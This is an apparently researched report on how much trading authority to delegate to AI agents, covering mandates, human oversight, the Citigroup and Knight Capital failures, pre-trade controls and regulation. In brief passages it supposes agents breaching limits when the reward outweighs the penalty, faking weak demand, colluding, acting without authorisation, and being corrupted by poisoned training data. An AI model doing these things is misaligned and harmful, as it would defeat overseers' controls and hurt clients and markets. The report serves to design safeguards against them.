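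The agent should be given a decision only if software can enforce the limits in advance, the fund has accepted the worst loss within them, and the decision stays inside instructions already given. This is better than adding the scores into a total, because a very good answer to one question could then cancel a disqualifying answer to another. Requiring a person's approval makes sense when that person knows something relevant that the agent doesn't and has time to use it. Decisions that would change the agent or its limits stay with people, since otherwise the agent could decide what to delegate to itself.

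The broker must also score repeated decisions together. One order priced ten cents too high costs an extra €500, but the hundred such orders needed to complete the purchase cost an extra €50,000, or 20 basis points. A cap on the size of each order does not limit this total.

FMSB's practitioners believe that risk depends more on the scope and complexity of the task than on the AI technique. By that reasoning, a neural network and a fixed rule that choose between the same exchanges should get about the same score. This seems right for most rows of the table except retraining, because a fixed rule can't rewrite itself.

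### The pension fund's mandate

The table leads to a short mandate, the written list of what the agent may decide alone, what needs approval and what is forbidden:

- The agent may choose the venue, the timing and the price of its buy orders, and their size up to 5,000 shares each.
- It needs approval to buy more than 10% of the shares traded in the market, or to pay more than €50.50 for any share.
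- It may never trade other securities, alter its own limits or retrain itself while live.

Each limit prevents something the others allow. Buying 5,000 shares at an even pace would take about five minutes, but without the volume limit the agent could send fifty orders of that size in one second. Without the price limit, it could stay within the other two limits and still keep buying as the price rose all afternoon.

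The 10% limit needs careful wording. If the broker measures it over the whole day, the agent could wait until the last half-hour to buy all 500,000 of its shares. Suppose 4.3 million shares have traded by then and another 700,000, including the agent's, trade before the close. The agent would account for exactly 10% of the day's volume but 71% of the volume in that half-hour. Measuring the agent's percentage of volume over every fifteen minutes prevents this.

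The volume limit may also stop the agent from completing the order. At 10%, the agent can buy all 500,000 shares in a day only if at least five million trade. If four million trade, it can buy only 400,000, and someone has to choose between exceeding the limit and leaving 100,000 shares unbought. That choice depends on how badly the fund wants the shares that day, and the agent doesn't have that information, so this is a good decision to send to a person for approval.

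The fund can calculate how much it has put at risk from the price limit. If the agent paid €50.50 for every share, the purchase would cost €250,000 more than at the decision price of €50.00. Most of that loss would come from a rising market, but the agent would have kept buying without asking anyone. A limit of €50.10 would reduce the exposure to €50,000. However, many shares move by 0.2% several times a day, so the approver would get frequent requests and might start agreeing to all of them.

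A request for approval also needs a named recipient and a default. The fund should decide on the price limit, because it pays the difference, while a senior trader at the broker can decide on the volume limit. If nobody answers, the agent keeps trading but must stay within its existing limits, because treating silence as consent could give it extra powers whenever the approver was away.

The three prohibitions are absolute for different reasons. Buying another security, even as a sensible hedge, lies outside the fund's order, so the broker's staff cannot approve it without a new instruction. Staff may change the agent's limits, but only through their own procedure and never at the agent's request mid-order. Retraining the agent while it is live would put an untested version into the market. FMSB, discussing market-making agents that learn continuously from their own trades, concedes that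 this much autonomy makes it hard to say how a firm should test the system or whether its controls are well designed.

Nobody can list every harmful action in advance, so the mandate should end with a rule that forbids the agent from doing anything the mandate does not permit. The mandate does not mention selling any of the fund's new shares, so this rule bars the fake sell orders that FMSB describes. The rule would not stop the agent from suddenly withdrawing its own buy orders to make demand look weak. A broker has to test for behaviour like that and also needs checks outside the agent to enforce the numerical limits.

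A pension fund can ask to see such a mandate before it hires a manager. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* describes a hypothetical hedge fund presenting three AI agents to a public pension fund. One drafts trade ideas, one monitors risk and one reconciles the accounts, and each reports to a human boss on the organization chart. The article recommends that asset owners find out what the agents can do, who watches them and whether the kill switch works. They would also need the mandate to see which decisions each boss has delegated, because the chart shows only who the boss is.

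### How much firms delegate now

In October 2026 the UK's central bank and its Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of the subject, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among these:

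- 80% had deployed AI agents, and 80% used them to support decisions.
- 46% had agents that act within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or making payments, or planned to within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

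FMSB observes that many firms already rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. This is consistent with the 9% figure, which describes the adoption of AI agents, a newer kind of software. Execution algorithms have sent orders without individual approval for decades, but firms do not usually call them AI agents.

FMSB sorts the uses of AI in wholesale markets by how close they come to the market. Support tools do jobs such as summarising research or turning a client's chat message into a draft trade, and usually don't interact with the market. Input modules supply forecasts to a larger system, such as an execution algorithm that uses AI to predict prices and volumes but ordinary code to split and schedule the order. FMSB's members mentioned this use most often. In the last group, AI is part of the system's logic and chooses the venue or splits the parent order. The pension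 fund's agent belongs in this group, which involves the most delegation.

FMSB also reports that no trading system in these markets is fully autonomous, because people can always intervene and separate controls check what the AI produces. By that standard, the fund's agent isn't fully autonomous either, although nobody approves its individual orders. FMSB based its account on conversations with its members, who have an interest in showing that existing controls are adequate. The UK figures are also self-reported by firms.

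Much of the gap between surveys probably comes from how they define autonomy. CIO Dive cites a report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That would be about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in Britain. An agent that may act within fixed rules has some autonomy, so a survey that counts every such agent will report a high figure. These figures are of little use unless the survey also establishes which decisions the agents make.

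Traders expect the change to be slow. In November, those in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They may well be right, but their own jobs are at stake. Some heads of markets are less patient. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, they consider replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager, and regard hedging and bond trading as ready for this change. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that large US banks are already giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management.

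Firms seem to meet the requirement for informed delegation less well than the low figures for autonomy suggest. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms in the UK survey rated most important. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A firm in that position has chosen to delegate without knowing much about how the software would act in its place.

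### Does a retail client gain or lose autonomy?

Private investors can delegate more than most institutions do. The US broker Alpaca released a connector in 2025 that lets a client's language model place orders in the client's account. The Indian broker Zerodha launched one the same year, but its hosted version could read an account but not trade in it. The cryptocurrency agents that Barton and colleagues studied traded their users' real money.

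In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong defines a financial agent by its power to create obligations. A simple script that can move money therefore qualifies, but a sophisticated chatbot that only explains a portfolio does not. An assistant that has only answered a client's questions becomes a financial agent when the client gives it permission to trade.

The argument that clients gain autonomy by delegating is serious. Many people don't carry out their savings plans because they are busy or panic when prices fall. An agent that buys €200 of an index fund every month, and sells nothing without asking, carries out the client's own decision. Preventing people from delegating in this way would also restrict their autonomy, and institutions have had such help for years.

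However, the client may not really be making the choice. In Barton and colleagues' study, users who believed they had set the strategy had left much of it to the developers of the system around the model. A client may also find it hard to take the decision back, because someone who has not followed their account for a year can press a stop button but may not know what to do with twelve leveraged positions.

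The pension fund has lawyers, a broker with a legal duty to it and perhaps a consultant who reads the mandate, but a retail client often has only a text box for giving instructions. A client who types "grow my savings" gives the agent a goal with no limits on the means, as the owner of Wellman's arbitrage agent did. A broker could protect the client's autonomy by blocking the agent from trading until the client has set a maximum loss, a list of permitted investments and a ban on borrowing, each starting from a cautious default. The client would then be delegating the choice of trades within a risk they had chosen. Gong states the aim for agents in general as "maximum safely delegable economic action", and for a client who can't judge the trades, that maximum may be quite small.

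## Making human oversight work at trading speed

The pension fund's mandate leaves some decisions to people and relies on somebody noticing if the agent trades badly within its limits. The broker can organise this oversight in three ways. A person can approve each order before it goes out, supervise the agent while it trades and intervene if necessary, or review its record every month or so and decide whether it should continue. These arrangements correspond roughly to what the European Commission's 2019 guidelines call human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The guidelines acknowledge that the first is often neither possible nor desirable.

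### How much a person can check

Suppose the agent splits the fund's purchase into 500 orders of 1,000 shares, and a trader spends 20 seconds considering each one. Approving them all would take about 2.8 hours, so three such clients would fill the trader's eight-and-a-half-hour trading day. The agent also cancels and reprices orders waiting in the book, and each change would need another approval.

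Twenty seconds is also too short to judge whether now is a good time to buy, and the market moves while the trader thinks. If the delays cost the fund an average of two cents a share, it loses €10,000, all the agent saved in the earlier example. Julia Leung, chief executive of Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), has called manual review of every intermediate step impractical, as reported in 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026).

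Alerts let a supervisor look only at unusual events, but there can still be too many to investigate. If each alert takes two minutes, one person can investigate 240 in eight hours. Suppose the broker's systems raise 1,000 alerts that day, which would take 33 hours to investigate, and ten of them are real problems. A supervisor who investigates them in random order will reach 2.4 of the ten on average, and has a 6% chance of reaching none.

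A supervisor who reaches an alert may still miss the problem it shows. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Trading alerts differ from these images, but if the 30% miss rate applied, the supervisor would recognise about 1.7 of the ten problems.

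Periodic review has no such time pressure. It suits slow problems, such as rising costs or a limit that somebody loosened and forgot about, but it comes too late to stop a problem that develops within an afternoon. The fund's order therefore needs supervision during the day as well as review afterwards.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Several of these safeguards failed together at Citigroup's London trading firm on 2 May 2022. The trading algorithm involved behaved as the firm expected and was not an AI agent. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks, each described the events in a *Final Notice* (2024).

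A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool the trader might have used to build it was unavailable, so he or she entered the order by hand and typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader did check the total, but in a field that relied on an unavailable price feed. The software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended amount. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

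At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the overridable warnings without reading to the end of the list. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and gave no figure because of the missing data. Automatic blocks that the trader could not override removed $248 billion of the basket. A second pop-up then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

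The algorithm accepted $189 billion of orders and began selling. Within six seconds it had raised 284 alerts about large orders. The team that normally watched for them was on leave and had handed over to another desk six minutes before the mistake. That desk didn't escalate the alerts, and as European markets fell, its staff phoned around the firm and read newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team, whose software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the selling had stopped.

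The trader found the mistake by chance at 09:07. While checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly, the trader noticed a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one. It took several attempts to cancel the orders, which stopped at 09:10:30.

By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

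Periodic review had failed as well. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff had raised the threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price move to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the incident. The PRA also found that equity derivatives traders had changed another limit 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

Automatic limits did far more than people to contain the mistake, blocking or suspending more than $400 billion of orders. The PRA concluded that a cap on the basket's total value, which Citigroup's New York desk already had, would have prevented the incident.

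### Trusting what the screen shows

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid shows without checking it against other information. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had an aid that monitored the instruments and was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the important events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

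The Citigroup trader similarly accepted one wrong figure when correct ones were on the same screen. This is a single case, and haste on a bank holiday morning could explain the error equally well.

Experiments with professional traders would be better evidence than experiments with students flying. The closest well-known work in finance is *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), in which Green and Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, with the help of a model's prediction. The participants couldn't reliably judge the model's accuracy or their own, and they didn't rely on the model more when it performed better. Traders know more about markets than these participants knew about lending, and they have more to lose. However, the result of a single execution is mostly noise, so experience may not teach traders when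 to distrust the agent.

People can also distrust a program too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. A supervisor who takes over after every expensive order would lose much of the agent's benefit, because bad luck alone can easily make an order cost 60 basis points more than expected. The supervisor needs criteria for intervening that don't depend on whether the last hour was profitable.

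### Arranging oversight that can work

Approving a plan takes much less time than approving every order. Before the market opens, the broker's trader could spend fifteen minutes reviewing a page that shows the total number of shares, their value, the expected cost, the pace of buying and the fallback if the agent stops.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no schedule to show on that page, because it chooses each action as the order book changes. The broker can instead run it through several hundred simulated days and show the trader the range of results. If the agent bought between 150,000 and 300,000 shares by noon on nearly all of those days, the trader has reason to intervene when it has bought 400,000 by noon in live trading, regardless of the price it paid.

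Plan approval can also fail. The Citigroup trader approved a total of $196 billion when the client's original instruction was for $58 million. A better design would require the approver to type in the total from that instruction and have software compare it with the order, which would have exposed the mistake at once. The software should also block the order when it can't calculate the total, rather than issue a warning with the figure missing.

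Alerts need to be few, and ranked by how much money is at risk and how soon someone must act. In the earlier example, if ranking put all ten real problems among the first 100 alerts, the supervisor could reach all ten in under three and a half hours. Grouping related alerts also helps. Citigroup's 284 alerts all came from one trader's basket, so a single message giving the basket's total value would have been much harder to overlook.

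Simply hiding alerts is dangerous, as the filter that removed 226 of them shows. The broker can test its own arrangements by planting simulated faults among the real alerts, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans. If the broker plants 20 faults and supervisors catch them all, it can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of similar ones. With frequent tests, supervisors also see problems more often, which should make real ones easier to recognise.

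The supervisor must be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. At an even pace the agent buys about 9,800 shares in ten minutes, so waiting ten minutes for a manager's permission to stop a faulty agent could put another €490,000 into bad purchases. If the agent is working properly, a ten-minute pause delays those purchases, and a five-cent rise in the price would cost the fund about €490. That difference justifies letting one person stop the agent but requiring a second to restart it. The broker must also not punish supervisors for false alarms, or they will start asking for permission before stopping the agent.

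Staff, including those who cover for holidays, should rehearse stopping the agent and taking over the order. At Citigroup, about three and a half minutes passed between the trader's check and the successful cancellation. The firm was selling an average of about $100 million a minute, so the delay may account for roughly $350 million of the sales. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. A useful rehearsal would therefore start with a planted fault and end with a human trader placing the next sensible order, with each step timed.

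Supervisors also need to know how stopping affects open positions. The pension fund is left only with an unfinished purchase, but a trader with two linked positions faces more risk, because stopping one side leaves the other exposed.

An earlier incident at Citigroup shows how this happens. In May 2018 a client wanted to move a holding from another bank, which required the firm to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it and sent an order for two million shares back to the closing auction with no price limit. They didn't see the rejected sale until the auction had closed, because their monitoring software neither linked the two orders nor ranked its alerts. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The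 supervisor of an automated trader therefore needs a screen that shows linked trades together, along with what the trader has bought, what it still has to buy and which orders are open.

### What the law requires

European law requires people to monitor algorithmic trading in real time, but not to approve each order. RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, assigns this monitoring to both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader and can challenge them. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and staff must respond in good time. Firms must also assess and validate their systems every year. FMSB confirms that these rules cover AI in trading systems, and doesn't expect firms to hand supervision to AI in the near term.

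Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. The article applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act lists in Annex III. The financial entries on that list cover judging whether individuals are creditworthy, with an exception for detecting fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Trading securities is not on the list, although some writing on AI in finance treats the whole industry as high-risk. Article 14 therefore doesn't bind the pension fund's agent, but the broker can still use it as a checklist.

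The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions applied from February 2025. The duties for listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A bank that also scores borrowers needs to check which date now applies to it, but neither date affects an execution agent.

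Sources disagree about whether the trading rules are enough for AI. Writing when the AI Act was still a proposal, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl call existing safeguards obsolete in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* and want rules matched to the risks of particular AI methods. FMSB sees no clear need for a separate AI regime. The Citigroup case gives FMSB's view some support, since the firm broke existing rules. But that case involved a typing error, so it offers no evidence about programs that learn to manipulate or collude without anyone intending it, which concern Azzutti and colleagues more.

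On 2 November 2026, Leung announced that Hong Kong's SFC would develop guidance specifically for AI agents in more autonomous applications. *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the guidance will be principles-based and preserve human oversight throughout the workflow. Leung was concerned that agents can compound errors over many steps, act without authorisation and unintentionally disrupt other firms. She suggested that firms first give agents more freedom in low-impact, reversible work such as back-office processes, and apply stricter safeguards to investment advice, portfolio decisions and trades.

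The SFC will base the guidance partly on trials and partly on a survey of 20 large institutions, reported in 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026). Of these institutions, 30% used AI agents and another 25% were piloting them, and some of the uses related to trading. The sample is small and includes only large firms, so it can't show how common agents are among Hong Kong's brokers.

### Is the overseer there to take the blame?

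The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed evidence that people mostly cannot do the oversight that policies expect of them. It concluded that such policies can make flawed algorithms look acceptable while shifting responsibility away from the people who chose the algorithms.

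Experiments on public opinion suggest the worry is realistic. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less than the human.

Regulators have been less willing to blame only the individual. The PRA described the Citigroup trader's typing error as only the immediate cause, and both fines penalised the firm for its poor controls. In Hong Kong, the SFC's chairman has said that firms remain responsible for tasks they delegate, according to 证券时报. An official of the city's banking regulator said it would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused a control failure, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). However, a firm can still dismiss a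 supervisor for missing an alert.

The objection therefore holds for badly designed oversight. If a broker gives one supervisor 1,000 alerts a day and a person can read only 240, most alerts will go unread, and the broker is responsible for that. But supervision can still prevent real losses when the supervisor has enough time, the right information and the power to stop the agent.

An approver can find out which kind of oversight a broker has by checking how many of the planted faults its supervisors catch. This is more informative than a log with no interventions all year, which could mean that the agent behaved well or that the supervisor stopped looking. If supervisors miss most of the faults, the broker should redesign the supervisor's job or give the agent less freedom, and should not count the supervisor as a safeguard until the results improve.

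## Limiting the damage from a faulty trader

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to notice and stop a faulty agent, and a program can trade a great deal in that time. Non-maleficence therefore requires automatic limits that work before anyone reacts. Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lacked such limits when a faulty trading program harmed the firm in 2012.

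### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code, which left Power Peg with no way to stop sending orders, and didn't retest the function.

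In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages on the router's eight servers from 27 July, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

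At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's software had recorded this, but the information never reached the router. Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had worked correctly, which then began running Power Peg too.

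In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

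Each failure suggests a requirement for the pension fund's broker:

| What went wrong at Knight | Requirement for the broker |
|---|---|
| An unused function stayed on live servers, and nobody retested it after a change | Delete unused code, and retest everything that a change touches |
| One of eight servers missed the update | Compare the version on every server with the approved one each morning, and keep the agent off if any differ |
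| Staff ignored 97 error emails | Treat any trading-system error before the open as a block until someone has explained it |
| The router kept trading after orders were complete | Have a separate program count the shares and stop the agent at 500,000 |
| A $2 million position limit had no connection to the router | Make every limit block orders by itself |
| Staff looked for the fault while the router traded | Disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards |

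Knight had set the $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. That account's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit could have stopped the router almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight already had an automatic stop for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build one.

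Knight's reviewers had missed the gap because they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one desk had mistakenly quoted prices based on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight responded by fixing only that desk's system. An approver should therefore start from the ways a trader could fail and look for the control that would contain each failure.

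### The checks an order passes through

Suppose the fund's agent decides to buy 1,000 shares at €50.03. Before the order reaches the exchange, it passes through pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block it.

The price collar comes first and rejects any order priced too far from a reference price, such as more than 20 cents above the current mid-price. Knight's cap of 9.5% from the best offers was too wide to help, and it didn't apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened. A collar also needs a current reference price. If the price feed stops or shows an impossible number, as it did at Citigroup, the collar should block every order until the feed recovers.

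The next check is on size. The mandate's limit of 5,000 shares, or about €250,000, would catch a typing error but not a loop of small orders. Knight's unwanted trades averaged only about 100 shares each. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, says firms should check the parent order and the running total of its child orders, as well as each child order, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop.

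A third check counts messages, meaning new orders, changes and cancellations. If the agent sends 500 orders in a day and reprices each one 20 times, it sends about 20 messages a minute. A limit of 200 a minute leaves room for busy periods but would quickly stop an agent sending hundreds of messages a second.

Position limits need to include open orders. Suppose the agent has bought 490,000 shares and has two orders for 5,000 shares waiting in the book. Another order for 5,000 could take the fund over its 500,000-share limit, but a check that counted only completed purchases, as Knight's position limits did, would let it through.

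Loss limits are harder to design for an execution agent. If the share price falls after the agent has bought, the fund has lost money but the agent may have done nothing wrong. A better measure is how much more the agent pays than the mid-price at the time of each purchase. The limit could, for instance, stop the agent if this difference averages more than five cents over fifteen minutes.

The last control is the kill switch, which cancels all of the agent's open orders and blocks new ones. It must do both because the agent may resend cancelled orders. Even then, some open orders may trade before the cancellations reach the exchange.

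### How much a cap saves

A faulty agent's loss depends on how large a position it builds and how far the price then moves against it:

largest loss ≈ the smaller of (buying speed × time to stop) and (position cap), × adverse price move

Suppose a fault makes the agent buy €200,000 of shares a second, about 245 times its normal pace. If a supervisor takes five minutes to stop it, the agent will have bought €60 million of shares. A €2 million cap would stop the buying after ten seconds. If the price then falls by 1%, the loss is €600,000 without the cap and €20,000 with it.

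A fall of 1% is optimistic for a mistake of this size. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and at that rate the loss would be €4.2 million without the cap and €140,000 with it. The cap probably saves more than the difference between these figures, because €60 million of hurried buying pushes the price up much further than €2 million does, and the price tends to fall back when the buying stops.

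The cap could apply to any fifteen minutes, but not to the whole day, because the fund wants to buy €25 million of shares. At an even pace, the agent spends about €735,000 in fifteen minutes. The mandate's limit of 10% of market volume would often take effect sooner, but it relies on a live count of everyone's trades, so a cap in euros is a useful backup if the count fails.

When the agent reaches the cap, it should stay off until a person restarts it. If the cap instead reset every fifteen minutes, a faulty agent could spend another €2 million each time and use up the €25 million in about three hours.

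### Why the controls sit outside the model

A cap is useless if the fault that makes the agent buy too much also disables the cap. This happened with Power Peg, whose stopping rule was part of the router's own code and broke during a routine change.

Learning makes the problem worse, because an agent taught a 5,000-share limit through deductions from its reward may still exceed it when the expected gain is larger than the penalty. Nobody can be sure what the agent will do in conditions that weren't in its training. A separate check only has to compare the number of shares with the limit, so engineers can test it thoroughly. For language-model agents, Barton and colleagues likewise concluded that limits should be enforced where orders leave the system.

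FMSB describes pre-trade controls as independent gateways outside the AI layer. Many firms in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) run these controls on an internal server, so an order that breaches a limit can't leave the firm.

ESMA seems to recommend something different, since it wants firms to hard-code limits within the algorithm where possible. It is concerned that traders might loosen a limit, or get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The broker can follow both recommendations by putting limits in ordinary code around the model, where training can't alter them, and repeating them at the gateway. An approver should rely on the gateway's limits, because a faulty update to the agent's software could remove the limits around the model.

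The gateway also needs its own price feed, or one bad price could cause the agent to place a faulty order and the gateway to approve it. The agent's login must not let it change limits or reach the exchange without going through the gateway.

### What European and American rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, makes most of these controls compulsory for algorithmic trading. Firms must have price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and message limits, and must count every order against the limits as soon as they send it. After a set number of repeated executions, a strategy must switch off until a designated person re-enables it. Firms must also be able to cancel any or all of their open orders immediately, and to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each one. Staff may override a block only for a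 specific trade in exceptional circumstances, with a check by the risk function and approval from a designated person.

The American equivalent is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). It applies to brokers with access to an exchange, whether or not they use algorithms. Their controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, though it may allocate some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

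The American rule leaves more decisions to the firm. It requires "reasonably designed" controls and doesn't specifically mention message limits or a kill switch. It was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate less than five months earlier. Because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, the certificate confirmed only that the firm had "processes" for complying. An approver should ask for test results as well as certificates.

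ESMA began a review of pre-trade controls after the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. It found that most firms had such controls but that their quality varied. The briefing that followed, which isn't binding, distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn them as an order approaches a limit. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as entering the order's details again. That might have helped at Citigroup, where the trader dismissed warnings without reading them.

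The FCA reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. But some firms' documents didn't make clear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. The review covered a small sample of specialist firms, so it provides little evidence about brokers that have only recently started using learning agents.

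### Releasing the agent in stages

RTS 6 requires a firm to set limits on a new algorithm's orders, positions, securities and trading venues before releasing it. The FCA found that firms release algorithms slowly and begin with small pilot trades, which staff examine closely. The fund's broker could first run the agent on live prices without sending its orders, then let it buy 5,000 shares a day, then 50,000, and then the full amount. The broker should decide in advance what result would stop the agent from moving to the next stage.

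A pilot with no faults is only limited evidence that the automated trader is safe. If 300 independent orders show no fault, the broker can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 1% of orders. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 orders, and even then a fault could affect, on average, one order in every two full-sized purchases of 500 orders each. Orders from the same calm week also resemble one another, so they provide little evidence of how the trader would behave in a crash.

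Knight also released its code in stages. But the retail programme that used the new flag didn't start until 1 August, so the earlier stages couldn't show what would happen when an order with that flag reached the eighth server. Each stage has to use the function that the broker wants to test.

### Testing under stress

RTS 6 requires firms to test their systems every year with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests show whether the system can handle the load, but not whether the agent will behave sensibly in a falling market.

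The firms in the FCA's review tested behaviour using invented scenarios, recordings of past crises or both, and some added new crises soon after they happened. The FCA found that other firms' simulations were unsophisticated, and that firms using outside suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' tests. Under RTS 6, those firms remain fully responsible for the testing.

Tests on recorded market data also can't reveal every fault. FMSB describes an agent that treats a price rise caused by its own buying as a signal to buy faster, which pushes the price up further. Testing can expose this loop only in a simulated market where prices react to the agent.

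The broker should also test the agent with a frozen price feed, a halt in trading of the share, and exchange confirmations delayed so that the agent can't determine whether an order arrived. In each test, engineers should check that the agent slows down or stops, and then disable that response to see whether the gateway still blocks the orders.

### Retraining as a new release

Retraining can change an agent's behaviour even when its code stays the same. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a large untested change.

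Suppose the broker retrains the agent every week and checks its choices in 1,000 fixed order-book situations. If each update changes a random 2% of the choices, comparing each version with the previous week's will show only a small change, but after six months the agent would choose differently from the approved version in about 41% of the situations. The broker should therefore compare each update with the approved version and require full testing once the difference passes a set level, such as 5%.

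Each retrained version should go through the same stages as a new agent, although the stages can be shorter if it behaves almost identically to the version it replaces. The broker needs to keep the old version and rehearse switching back, because Knight made its problem worse by restoring old code in a hurry.

### Poisoned data and injected instructions

Some faults are caused deliberately through data poisoning, which means corrupting the information a model learns from or acts on so that it behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might create misleading patterns in the market data that a broker uses for retraining. AFM lists poisoned data among the risks to the whole market, along with AI agents in high-speed trading. In its pessimistic scenario for the next decade, false information remains in language models even after its source has disappeared.

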